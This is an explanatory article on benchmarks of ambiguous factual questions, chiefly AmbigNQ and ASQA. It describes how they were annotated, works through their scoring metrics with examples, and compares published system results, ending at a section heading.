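# Benchmarks of ambiguous questions in open-domain question answering

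## What makes a question ambiguous, and what a benchmark can test

Benchmarks of ambiguous questions are collections of factual questions, some of which have several correct answers depending on what the asker meant. Researchers use them to test whether a question-answering system, now usually a large language model, notices the ambiguity or just answers. For example, "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone come out?" has two correct answers for the film. According to Wikipedia, it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British and American cinemas on 16 November. The right date depends on whether the asker means the first screening or the first day anybody could buy a ticket. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which introduced one of the first datasets of this kind, includes the word "movie" in its version of the question. Without that word, the question could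 also be about the 1997 novel.

A reading of a question is one thing the asker could reasonably have meant. A question is ambiguous when it has two or more readings with different correct answers. If the film had premiered and opened on the same day, the wording would be just as loose, but both readings would have the same answer. Ambiguity therefore depends on the facts as well as the words, and a person who doesn't know about the premiere can't detect it from the question alone.

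### Where the questions come from

These datasets belong to open-domain question answering, the task of answering factual questions with no document supplied in advance. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) specifies only that the input is a question and the output is an answer, and leaves the source of evidence to whoever builds the system. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) describes the common designs. Some systems search a large corpus such as Wikipedia and extract or compose the answer from the passages they find. Others are language models that answer from what they learned in training.

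Much of the work on ambiguity builds on one dataset, NQ-Open. Lee and colleagues created it from Natural Questions, a Google collection of real search queries that annotators answered from Wikipedia pages. To make the test open-domain, they kept only the questions with short answers (at most five tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and discarded the pages. That left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. They scored by exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it equals one of the reference strings, ignoring minor differences such as capitalization.

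People typing a search query don't yet know the answer, so they can't know which distinctions will matter. Someone asking when a film came out, for example, has no reason to add "in cinemas" if they have never heard of its London premiere.

Five annotators answered each question in the test set. Min and colleagues compared their answers in pairs and found agreement of only 49.2%, which they attributed largely to ambiguous questions. But they compared the answers as strings, so "1979" and "June 1979" count as a disagreement. The test set also leans towards hard questions, because it includes any question for which at least one of the five annotators found a short answer. A question that any given annotator has a 50% chance of answering had a 97% chance of entering the test set, against 50% for the development set, which used one annotator. The low agreement is still good evidence against assuming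 that each search query has one answer, but it is a bad estimate of how many queries are ambiguous. To estimate that, Min and colleagues had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every answer, and the crowdworkers found at least two for more than half of the development and test questions.

Ordinary scoring hides much of this, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches any annotator's answer. When Min and colleagues accepted only the first answer on record, the score of a leading retrieval system of the time fell from 41.5% to 29.8%. Some of the lost points must come from different spellings of the same answer, but others presumably come from questions where the system chose a valid reading that the first annotator did not.

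### Four reasons why answers vary

When five people answer the same question, or one model answers it five times, the answers may differ for largely unrelated reasons.

One is that the question has several readings. "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" has the answer 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for his son, Clay Matthews III, who also played American football. Min and colleagues sorted 100 of their development questions by type and found that mix-ups between people or things with the same name made up only 23%. Uncertainty about which event the asker meant was more common, at 39%: the couple in *Grey's Anatomy* marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. (A question could fall under more than one type.)

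A question can also leave out a detail. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, cite "Ok Google, what's the capital?", which nobody can sensibly answer without knowing the country. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, distinguishes requests with several readings, each of which gives a potentially complete answer, from requests missing critical information, which can't be fulfilled until somebody supplies it.

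An underspecified question leaves out information needed to settle its reading, such as a year or a place. For factual questions, the line between underspecified and ambiguous is blurry, because many questions are both. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give the example "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which doesn't name a country. Filling in the United States or Britain gives two readings with two dates. Researchers also classify these questions inconsistently. Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, found that two earlier taxonomies put the same question, about Gwen Stacy's real name in a Spider-Man film, in quite different categories.

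Other questions have one reading and several compatible answers. West Germany won the World Cup in 1954, 1974 and 1990, so "When did West Germany win the World Cup?" has three correct answers. A system can list all three years and doesn't need to ask which win the user meant. But datasets do not reliably separate such questions from ambiguous ones. For a query about the award Leonardo DiCaprio won for *The Revenant*, NQ-Open lists a BAFTA, an Academy Award and a Golden Globe as answers. Min and colleagues' annotators split the query into a separate question for each award, as if the asker had only one of them in mind.

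Finally, the model may lack the relevant knowledge. A model that hasn't learned when an obscure film came out can give a different date on every attempt, even if the question is clear. Any method that detects ambiguity from changes in the answers can therefore mistake missing knowledge for ambiguity.

Huang and colleagues tried to separate errors caused by missing detail in the question from errors caused by missing knowledge in the model. They took questions from existing benchmarks that a classifier had marked as underspecified, and had one model rewrite each question so that it pointed clearly to the reference answer. A different model then answered the rewritten question. If the answering model lacked the fact, a clearer question should not help much. But on Natural Questions, the score for word overlap with the reference answer rose from 37.0 to 57.3 for GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and from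 38.8 to 50.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For example, GPT-4o answered the question in the paper's title with "Leicester City". That is defensible if "the championship" means England's second division, but it was marked wrong because the reference answer was Manchester City.

The rewriting model could see the reference answer, so it may have added hints to the questions. Huang and colleagues found few shared words between the rewritten questions and the answers, but a hint does not need to share words with the answer, and they call the result an upper bound. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that their writers had already made detailed, rewriting raised GPT-4o's score by less than eight points and lowered Gemini's by 1.6 points.

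### What a system can do about it

Faced with the Harry Potter question, a system has roughly five options.

| Response | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Answer one reading silently | "16 November 2001." |
| State the reading assumed | "It opened in cinemas on 16 November 2001." |
| List all readings | "It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November." |
| Ask | "Do you mean the premiere or the cinema release?" |
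| Decline | "I can't give you a date for that." |

A system flags ambiguity when it shows the user that the question could mean more than one thing. It can do this by stating the reading it answers, listing the possible readings, or asking the user which reading they meant, which is called asking a clarifying question.

Tanjim and colleagues compare three strategies by how much the user learns and what happens if the system guesses wrong. Rewriting the query to be more specific is high risk, because the user is never told about the guess. They rate a long answer covering all the readings as low risk and a clarifying question as no risk. That last rating seems too generous, because a clarifying question takes an extra turn, which is wasted if the user didn't care about the difference. Min and colleagues chose lists of answers partly to avoid prolonging the search. For Harry Potter, the list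 adds only half a sentence. For "Who was the president?", another of Su and Cardie's examples, a full list would be useless and asking is the obvious choice.

An ambiguous question has no single right response, so anyone who builds a benchmark has to decide which responses earn credit. Su and Cardie check each response for an answer, a clarifying question, and a refusal or request for more information. They count a reply that gives both Harry Potter dates with an explanation simply as an answer, the same as a reply that gives one date and no explanation. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a benchmark of underspecified financial questions, has a reference answer for each reading and also scores the basis that an answer states, so a model can earn some credit by saying what it assumed.

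A benchmark can test three abilities: finding the answers, recognising that the question is ambiguous, and acting on that recognition when a user asks the question. Min and colleagues' task, AmbigQA, tests the first. The system must produce every plausible answer to a question and pair each with a disambiguated question, a minimal rewrite of the original for which only that answer is correct. A judgement test measures recognition by asking the model directly whether a question is ambiguous. A behaviour test measures the third ability by presenting the question as a user would and classifying the response.

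A reader or model can have one of these abilities without the others, so a good result on one type of test is weak evidence about the others. A careful reader may suspect that "come out" is imprecise without knowing either date. A model may give a single date by default even if it would call the question ambiguous when asked, and Su and Cardie report that this happens often.

### The scores

Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference answers that it found. F1 combines them:

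F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the references are the two Harry Potter dates. A system that gives only the cinema release date has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, which is a fairly generous score for silently picking one of two readings. A system that gives both dates plus a wrong one has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80, so it scores higher despite the error. The F1 for giving one correct answer falls as the number of readings grows. Four actresses played a Kelly or Kellie on *The Drew Carey Show*, and when Min and colleagues' system named one of them, it scored 0.40.

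The same arithmetic works for judgement tests, where the "answers" are labels. Imagine 100 questions, of which the annotators labelled 50 ambiguous and 50 unambiguous. (Such verdicts, like the annotators' lists of answers, are the reference labels.) A model calls 60 questions ambiguous and is right about 40 of them. For the ambiguous class, precision is 40/60, recall is 40/50 and F1 is 72.7 on a scale of 100. The model calls the other 40 unambiguous and is right about 30, which gives an F1 of 66.7 for that class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. Compare this with a program that ignores the question and always outputs "ambiguous":

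| Score | The model | Always "ambiguous" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| F1, ambiguous class | 72.7 | 66.7 |
| F1, unambiguous class | 66.7 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 69.7 | 33.3 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0 |

On a balanced set with two classes, a system that labels every question ambiguous gets 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 33.3. Its F1 on the ambiguous class alone is 66.7, so reporting F1 for just one class can make a useless system look decent. Qwen3-4B, the small open-weight model that Huang and colleagues used as their classifier, reached 71% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 70 on an almost evenly split set. It did far better than a system that always gives the same answer, but still misclassified more than a quarter of the questions.

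When a test set has more questions of one kind than the other, always giving the more common answer scores above 50%. Su and Cardie's sample has 575 ambiguous questions and 425 unambiguous ones, so always answering "ambiguous" would be right 57.5% of the time. In their judgement test, GPT-4 was right on about 90% of the unambiguous questions and 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones, depending on whether it also saw passages from Wikipedia. Its overall accuracy was therefore around 47 to 54%, which is worse than always answering "ambiguous", and that figure alone would not show that most of its errors were on ambiguous questions.

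Some detectors output a number instead of a label, for example a measure of how much a model's answers vary. The usual score for these detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher number than a randomly chosen unambiguous one. Suppose three ambiguous questions get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unambiguous ones get 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Computing AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, but a working system needs one to decide when to ask for clarification.

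Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. The table uses it to compare a system with the annotators, but it is more commonly used to compare annotators with each other. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If two annotators each mark 10 questions out of 100 as ambiguous, they can be expected to agree on about 82 by chance. If they agree on 90, kappa is only 0.44.

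## AmbigNQ: crowdworkers search for every answer

Min and colleagues built the AmbigNQ dataset for the AmbigQA task in 2020. It contains 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, each with all the answers that crowdworkers could find in English Wikipedia. Many later studies take their questions from it, so its annotation rules still affect results.

### How the workers annotated a question

Min and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept those who passed a qualification test. For each question, a worker used Google to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. The annotators of Natural Questions had worked from a single page per question, so they had little chance of noticing a reading that only another page covers.

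If a question had one answer, the worker recorded it with alternative spellings. If it had several, the worker also wrote a disambiguated question for each, changing as few words as possible, so the changed words show what the ambiguity is about. In an example from the dataset's documentation about the founding of New York City, one rewrite adds "with dutch protection" and has the answer 1624, while the other adds "and renamed with english name" and has the answer 1664.

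The answer to "When does the new Family Guy season come out?" changes almost every year. For questions that depend on the date, Min and colleagues told workers to cover at most the three most recent events before 1 January 2018. This keeps the lists short but creates ambiguity that the asker probably never had in mind, since someone who typed that question in the summer of 2016 only wanted the date of the next season. The rule also ties the answers to 2017, so a system that gives the date of today's new season gets no credit.

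Two workers, called generators, independently annotated each development and test question. A third worker, the validator, had access to the pages the generators had opened and also searched Wikipedia. The validator then accepted or rejected each generator's list, or combined the valid parts into a new one. Min and colleagues skipped validation when the generators' answers matched exactly. For each training question, they used one generator and no validator.

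| Split | Questions | Workers per question | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | one generator | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | two generators, one validator | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test | 2,004 | two generators, one validator | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

(The shares are rounded, so some rows don't add up to 100%.) The training questions have fewer answers, presumably because a worker working alone misses some, so a model trained on them learns from lists that are a bit too short. The test questions have the most answers, which fits the test set's bias towards hard questions.

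The share of ambiguous questions also depends on how you count. The data files keep each accepted annotation separately, so the same question can have one list with a single answer and another with two. Min and colleagues use the shortest accepted list, which makes 51% of the development questions ambiguous. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023) counts a question as ambiguous if at least one annotator found several answers, which gives 1,172 of the 2,002, or 59%. Roughly 150 development questions are therefore ambiguous only under the second convention. This makes little difference when the task is to find answers, but it matters when researchers turn AmbigNQ into a yes-or-no test of ambiguity, as Su and Cardie do.

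### Six types of ambiguity

Here is the full breakdown of the 100 development questions that Min and colleagues sorted by type:

| Type | Share | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | In which season do Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*? | Season 5 (informally); season 7 (legally) |
| Which property | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25; 26 with a bonus episode |
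| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | 69.5 (Jr.); 91.5 (III) |
| Which type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong (the group); Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| Which date of asking | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | 1 October 2017 (season 16); 25 September 2016 (season 15); 27 September 2015 (season 14) |
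| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was British PM and viceroy during the Quit India Movement? | Winston Churchill; Victor Hope |

The shares add up to 121% because a question can have more than one type. They are rough estimates from a sample of 100, so the 39% could easily be 30% or 48% in the whole set.

These types need different responses. Somebody who asks about the prime minister and the viceroy wants both names, so there is nothing to clarify. For the song, "Brooke Ligertwood of Hillsong" covers both readings. A clarifying question makes more sense for the two Clay Matthewses, since few people want the statistics of both father and son. AmbigNQ treats all of these the same way, as a list of answers with a rewritten question for each.

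### Three scores

A system's output for a question is a list of m pairs, each with a rewritten question and an answer. The reference list has n such pairs. Every pair in the output gets a credit c between 0 and 1. If its answer matches no reference answer, c is 0. If it does match one, c is the similarity f between the system's rewrite and the rewrite in that reference pair. Then:

precision = (c₁ + … + cₘ) / m

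recall = (c₁ + … + cₘ) / n

F1 combines the two as before, and the three scores differ only in f. The answers-only score sets f to 1, so the rewrites don't count. The second score uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares runs of up to four words and penalises output shorter than the reference. Min and colleagues devised the third, EDIT-F1. It lists the words that the predicted and reference rewrites each add to or delete from the original question, then computes the F1 between the two lists.

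Suppose the reference rewrites of "When did the Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" end in "movie premiere in London?" (4 November 2001) and "movie come out in cinemas?" (16 November 2001). A system finds both dates, but its rewrites end in "movie premiere?" and "movie come out in 2001?".

The answers-only score is 1. For EDIT-F1, the first reference rewrite makes five edits, deleting "come" and "out" and adding "premiere", "in" and "London". The system made three of these and no others, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its credit is 0.75. The second reference rewrite adds "in" and "cinemas", while the system added "in" and "2001", so its credit is 0.5. Both lists have two pairs, so the final score is the average of the two credits, 0.63.

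| Output | Answers only | BLEU | EDIT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates, with the reference rewrites | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both dates, with the rewrites above | 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Both dates, with the original question repeated | 1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Cinema date only, with the original question repeated | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0 |

BLEU is close to useless here, because most of the words in a rewrite come from the original question and a system can score 0.79 by copying it. EDIT-F1 fixes that, but it can give credit for edits that don't resolve the ambiguity. Both dates fall in 2001, so "in 2001" doesn't distinguish them, but it still gets half credit because the word "in" matches.

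Many researchers report just the answers-only score. The official evaluation script accepts a plain list of answers, in which case it skips the other two scores. Min and colleagues' leaderboard ranks systems trained on AmbigNQ by the sum of answers-only F1 and EDIT-F1, and the rest by answers-only F1 alone. The test answers are secret, and developers have to email their predictions to get a test score, which helps explain why some later papers use the development set.

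### What a system earns if it never notices ambiguity

Imagine a system that always gives one correct answer and has no notion of ambiguity. On a question with n answers its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/n, so its answers-only F1 is 2/(n + 1). That is 1 for a question with one answer, 0.67 for two, 0.5 for three and 0.4 for four. Weighting these by the development set's shares, and counting "four or more" as four, gives:

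(0.49 × 1 + 0.23 × 0.67 + 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 0.4) / 0.99 ≈ 0.77

(The 0.99 corrects for rounding in the shares.) On the ambiguous questions alone, the same system would get about 0.55.

A system that gives one correct answer to each question can score 77 out of 100 on the answers-only F1 without recognising any ambiguous questions. The metric therefore mostly measures whether a system finds correct answers, and listing further readings can add at most 23 points.

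A system built to maximise its expected score will also leave out some readings. Suppose it can give two correct answers, one certain to be in the references and the other with an estimated probability p of being there. Listing both gives an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.67, and listing only the first gives p × 0.67 + (1 − p) × 1. Listing both gives the higher expected score only when p is above one half. A user might well want to hear about a reading that has a 30% chance of being the intended one, but the scoring discourages mentioning it.

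Suppose a system has identified two readings of a question but can answer only the first reliably. Listing a wrong second answer gives an F1 of 0.5, against 0.67 for leaving it out, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a one in three chance of being right. Below that, the system scores best by giving one answer and not mentioning the other reading, even though it has detected the ambiguity. It gets no credit for adding "there was also an earlier premiere, but I don't know the date".

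The answers-only score can also be too high for a list of answers. "4 November 2001; 16 November 2001" gets full marks with no explanation of what each date refers to.

### The first systems, and the next year's

Min and colleagues' main system, SpanSeqGen, first retrieves Wikipedia passages. BART, a 2019 language model that turns one text into another, then takes the question and as many of the passages as fit, and generates one or more answers in sequence. A second BART model rewrites the question for each answer, using the passages and the full list of answers.

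The paper compares SpanSeqGen with a pipeline that works in the opposite order. A classifier first decides from the question alone whether it is ambiguous. If so, a model writes disambiguated questions without seeing any passages, and a standard question-answering system answers each one. The pipeline scored 24.8 on the test set, compared with 33.5 for SpanSeqGen. The lower score is unsurprising because the readings often depend on facts that the question doesn't contain.

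A method called co-training drew more training data from the rest of NQ-Open, where each question has a known answer but nobody had searched for others. Several trained copies of SpanSeqGen were each given the known answer as the start of a list to continue. If most copies added the same further answer, that answer went into the training data. If every copy stopped after the known answer, the question went in as having one answer. Co-training raised the test score to 35.9.

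Later systems improved on this quickly. Shao and Huang (2021), in *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework*, compared their own system with REFUEL and JPR, both from the same year. REFUEL generates disambiguated questions and feeds them back in to find more answers. JPR is designed to choose passages that cover different answers. All figures in the table are answers-only F1.

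| System | Development, all | Development, ambiguous | Test, all | Test, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite first, then answer (2020) | 28.1 | 21.9 | 24.8 | 18.8 |
| SpanSeqGen (2020) | 39.7 | 29.3 | 33.5 | 24.5 |
| SpanSeqGen with co-training (2020) | 42.3 | 31.7 | 35.9 | 26.0 |
| REFUEL (2021) | 48.3 | 37.3 | 42.1 | 33.3 |
| JPR (2021) | 48.5 | 37.6 | 43.5 | 34.2 |
| Recall-then-verify (2021) | 52.1 | 41.6 | 46.2 | 37.1 |

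Even the best of these is far below the 77 that a system would get by giving one correct answer to every question, and below the 55 that such a system would get on the ambiguous questions. The 2020 systems did much worse on BLEU and EDIT-F1. The co-trained version scored 11.5 and 6.3 on the test set, so its output almost never showed what distinguished its answers.

Shao and Huang studied why such systems miss answers. They built one that read ten passages at once, selected using the reference answers. The passages contained 3,670 reference answers, but the system listed only 1,554 of them. To test whether evidence for one answer kept the system from listing another, they took 179 questions where it had listed one answer and missed another, and removed passages supporting the listed one. For 43.6% of these questions, the system then produced an answer it had missed before, although the original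 passages had contained it.

One approach judges each possible answer separately. A model reads each passage on its own and proposes anything that might be an answer, which produces about 29 candidates per question, most of them wrong. A second model then checks each candidate against the ten passages most relevant to it. This approach found 2,046 reference answers.

The score probably understates real performance. Shao and Huang checked 25 predictions scored as wrong, and only 20% were actually wrong. Another 52% were reference answers in different words, which exact matching rejects, and 28% were valid answers missing from the annotations. The sample is tiny, but if most of the answers a measure rejects are correct, it can't be used to rank systems a point or two apart.

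### Recent results

In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured fairly directly the harm from ignoring ambiguity. They used reinforcement learning to train language models with 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia in several steps. One version, SinSearch, learned from a single reference answer per question, while A²Search learned from the same questions with alternative answers added for 19% of them. To find these alternatives, the researchers ran five existing search models 16 times on each question and kept a differing answer only if at least three of four commercial language models judged that the retrieved evidence supported it. A²Search received a higher reward for a higher answers-only F1.

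On AmbigNQ's development set, SinSearch, which always gave one answer, scored 44.6 with exact matching. A²Search, which had learned to list several, scored 48.1, only 3.5 points higher. For 3-billion-parameter models, the gap was 4.9 points.

If a single-answer system scores 77 when it is always right, then a score of 44.6 means it gave a valid answer to roughly 58% of the questions. Raising that to 62% would improve the score as much as A²Search did, without the system ever listing a second answer. Pooling the answers from several runs of a single-answer system also raises the score. When Zhang and colleagues pooled three attempts by ReSearch-32B, a larger model, its score rose from 44.1 to 47.8 because its answers varied between runs, although it was no better at recognising ambiguity.

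Training on AmbigNQ gave a score of 47.5, slightly lower than A²Search achieved without it. Shao and Huang reported a higher score, 52.1, in 2021, but the two papers' scores may not be strictly comparable because Zhang and colleagues use their own version of the metric.

The most recent answer-set results come from *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and three smaller models on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ. For each reading, the reference answer counted only if the model gave it in at least nine of ten attempts at the disambiguated question. The resulting F1 therefore measures how well the model covers the readings it can answer. A language model matched the answers to the references, so differences in wording matter less. For both reasons, these figures can't be compared with the ones above.

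When asked once to list all plausible answers, GPT-5.5 got an F1 of 46.9, with a precision of 54.9 and a recall of 61.1. It therefore left out almost two fifths of the answers it could give when someone spelled out the reading. It matched the reference set exactly for only 16.8% of the questions.

Some of that is due to errors in the dataset. On 100 questions that Tang and colleagues selected and corrected by hand, the same request gave an F1 of 68.5. Most of the improvement was in precision, which rose to 79.2, while recall rose only to 68.6. Bad reference lists seem to explain many of the extra answers marked wrong, but far fewer of the omissions.

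Tang and colleagues also propose a method, CircleClar. The model lists answers six times, writes a disambiguated question for each candidate and then answers that question ten times. A candidate stays on the list only if the model gives it as the answer at least six times out of ten. This raised F1 on AmbigNQ from 24.5 to 46.3 for the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and from 38.3 to 46.6 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.4 points, to 49.3, because it already made up fewer answers. An older method, ICE, which generates clarifications first and then answers them, did better with GPT-5.5, with a precision of 61.6 and a recall of 83.1. However, Tang and colleagues chose ICE's cut-off to maximise F1 on each dataset, which inflates its scores.

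These results depend heavily on the choice of reference. With CircleClar, Qwen3-30B-A3B matched its own reference set exactly for 35.0% of the AmbigNQ questions, and GPT-5.5 for only 19.9%. The weaker model presumably did better because it can reliably answer fewer readings. Its reference sets are therefore smaller, and an empty list counts as a perfect match when it can't reliably answer any of the readings.

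Some studies use AmbigNQ's questions but not its answer sets. In *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024) told GPT-4o to reply with "ONLY one answer" and measured how similar its reply was in meaning to a reference answer. The average similarity was 0.76 for the original questions and 0.86 for versions disambiguated by humans. This suggests that clearer questions help, but the instruction to give one answer kept the model from listing different readings. They counted 879 of the 1,000 "ambiguous" questions in their sample as having a single answer, a much larger share than the 53% that Min and colleagues report for the training set the sample came from.

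### No credit for asking

AmbigNQ never requires a system to put a question to the user. There is no user in the test, only a question and a file of predictions, and the scoring script has no way to reply. Here is how the five possible responses to the Harry Potter question would score, assuming that any answers are correct and any stated readings match the reference rewrites:

| Response | Answers only | EDIT-F1 |
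|---|---|---|
| Answer one reading silently | 0.67 | 0 |
| State the reading assumed | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| List both readings | 1 | 1 |
| Ask | 0 | 0 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

EDIT-F1 rewards a system for showing the user what it assumed, so it is the closest AmbigNQ comes to testing whether systems flag their assumptions. The answers-only score, which most of these later results use, doesn't distinguish a silent guess from a stated assumption. Both metrics give a good clarifying question the same score as a refusal. On answers alone, a system that asks "Do you mean the premiere or the cinema release?" scores lower than one that guesses.

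## ASQA: one long answer that covers the readings

AmbigNQ gives a list of short answers for each ambiguous question. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) argued that a list may not satisfy the person who asked, who often doesn't know why there are several answers or how they relate. Their example is "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" Charles X was king until 2 August and Louis Philippe I from 9 August, according to Weights & Biases' introduction to the dataset, also titled *ASQA*. A list of the two names is correct, but it leaves out the July Revolution, which is why France had two rulers that year.

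In ASQA (Answer Summaries for Questions which are Ambiguous), the answer to an ambiguous question is a paragraph. The dataset contains 6,316 questions from AmbigNQ, each with one or two answers of about 65 words that cover all the question's readings.

### How the answers came about

Stelmakh and colleagues started with the 7,207 AmbigNQ questions that at least one annotator had marked as ambiguous. Each had between 2 and 46 readings. They dropped 417 questions with more than six readings so that a coherent paragraph could cover every reading, which left 6,790. They then dropped another 474 because their own annotators doubted AmbigNQ's readings.

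The first cut limits what ASQA can test, because it removes the cases where asking the user makes the most sense.

The dataset has 4,353 training questions with one long answer each, plus 948 development and 1,015 test questions with two each. TensorFlow's catalogue lists only the training and development questions.

The 27 annotators were native English speakers who worked on the task full-time. Each practised on three questions, reviewed their mistakes in a video session and then took a five-question exam. Some practice answers left out whole readings, but the exam answers were consistently good, and all 27 got the job. They spent an average of 15 minutes on each question.

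Each long answer in ASQA was meant to be complete, comprehensive, fluent and attributable. A complete answer contains every short answer in a suitable context. A comprehensive answer has enough detail for the reader to understand why the question is ambiguous and how the short answers relate. An attributable answer is supported by Wikipedia. Annotators attached a source passage to every fact they added.

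The interface showed annotators AmbigNQ's disambiguated questions and short answers, so they didn't have to find the ambiguity themselves. It also warned them if their text left out a short answer.

### Scoring a paragraph

The main score, Disambig-F1, tests whether the long answer contains enough information to answer each disambiguated question. The scoring program gives the long answer to a reading-comprehension model, a version of RoBERTa trained to extract short answers from a passage. For each of the n readings, the model receives the disambiguated question and extracts an answer. The program then computes φ, the F1 for word overlap between the extracted answer and the reference answer:

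score for one question = (φ₁ + … + φₙ) / n

Disambig-F1 averages this score over all questions. A simpler measure, STR-EM, is the share of reference short answers that appear word for word in the long answer.

ROUGE-L compares the wording with a human answer. It uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, and the two texts have a and b words, then:

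ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + b)

If there are two human answers, the higher score counts. The overall score, DR (Disambiguation-ROUGE), is the geometric mean:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

Suppose the human answer is "Charles X ruled France until he abdicated on 2 August 1830 after the July Revolution. Louis Philippe I became king on 9 August." A system writes "Charles X ruled France until August 1830, and Louis Philippe replaced him."

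When the reading model gets the question about the king before 2 August, it extracts "Charles X", so φ is 1. For the king from 9 August it extracts "Louis Philippe", which has two of the three words in "Louis Philippe I", so φ is 0.8. Disambig-F1 is the average, 0.9. The two texts have 23 and 12 words and share a sequence of 9, so ROUGE-L is 18/35, or 0.51. DR is √(0.9 × 0.51), or 0.68. (The real DR combines averages over the whole dataset.)

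| Answer | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Charles X ruled France in 1830." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| "Charles X ruled France until August 1830, and Louis Philippe replaced him." | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| The same, ending "…replaced him before Napoleon II took over." | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

STR-EM gives the first and second answers the same score, because the second leaves out the "I" (assuming the references list no shorter form of the name). The third answer invents a ruler but loses only four points, all from ROUGE-L, and five harmless extra words would have lowered its score as much. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that STR-EM and Disambig-F1 measure only recall, though they expect that invented readings will sometimes confuse the reading model and lower Disambig-F1 too.

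### People and the first systems

The first systems used T5, a 2019 language model that Stelmakh and colleagues trained on ASQA, and passages from JPR, the retrieval system that did well on AmbigNQ. These are scores on the development set:

| Answers from | Words | ROUGE-L | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, repeated eight times | 72 | 15.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| JPR's top passage, unedited | 197 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 28.1 |
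| T5 from memory | 63 | 33.5 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
| T5 with five JPR passages | 72 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 33.7 |
| T5 with the annotators' evidence | 83 | 46.6 | 88.7 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| People given only the question | 74 | 45.8 | 51.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| People given AmbigNQ's answers | 65 | 49.4 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 61.8 |

T5 did badly without retrieval, and it also failed to use much of what JPR found. The five retrieved passages had a Disambig-F1 of about 45 when scored as if they were the answer, while the answers T5 wrote from them scored 26.4. T5 invented some facts, such as a 2016 mayoral election in St Petersburg, Florida. Asked when "under God" entered the Pledge of Allegiance, it gave the right date for the change in wording, 14 June 1954, which earns credit under STR-EM even though the answer never mentioned the words "under God".

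The bottom row is a ceiling rather than a fair human score, because its annotators had the short answers in front of them. Their text contained 98.4% of the short answers, but their Disambig-F1 was only 77.4, so the reading model fails on many good answers. The fairer comparison is with people who had to find the readings themselves. On 200 of the questions, they included only about half of the reference answers, either because they missed the other readings or because they didn't think them worth mentioning.

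To check whether DR agrees with human judgement, the researchers compared pairs of answers to 45 questions without knowing who or what had written them. The answers came from four systems and the two groups of people. DR's correlation with overall preference was 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Disambig-F1 and 0.82 for ROUGE-L.

That sounds impressive, but each correlation rests on six points, and the two human groups are far ahead of the systems on both axes. Among the three systems that used retrieval, the one with the highest DR did worst with the judges:

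| System | DR | Score in pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| T5 with five passages | 33.7 | 36.7% |
| T5 with one passage | 29.2 | 41.1% |
| JPR's top passage | 28.1 | 37.8% |

With 45 questions, these gaps could easily be noise. The study is decent evidence that DR can separate good answers from bad ones, but very little evidence that it can rank similar systems.

### From ambiguity to citations and retrieval

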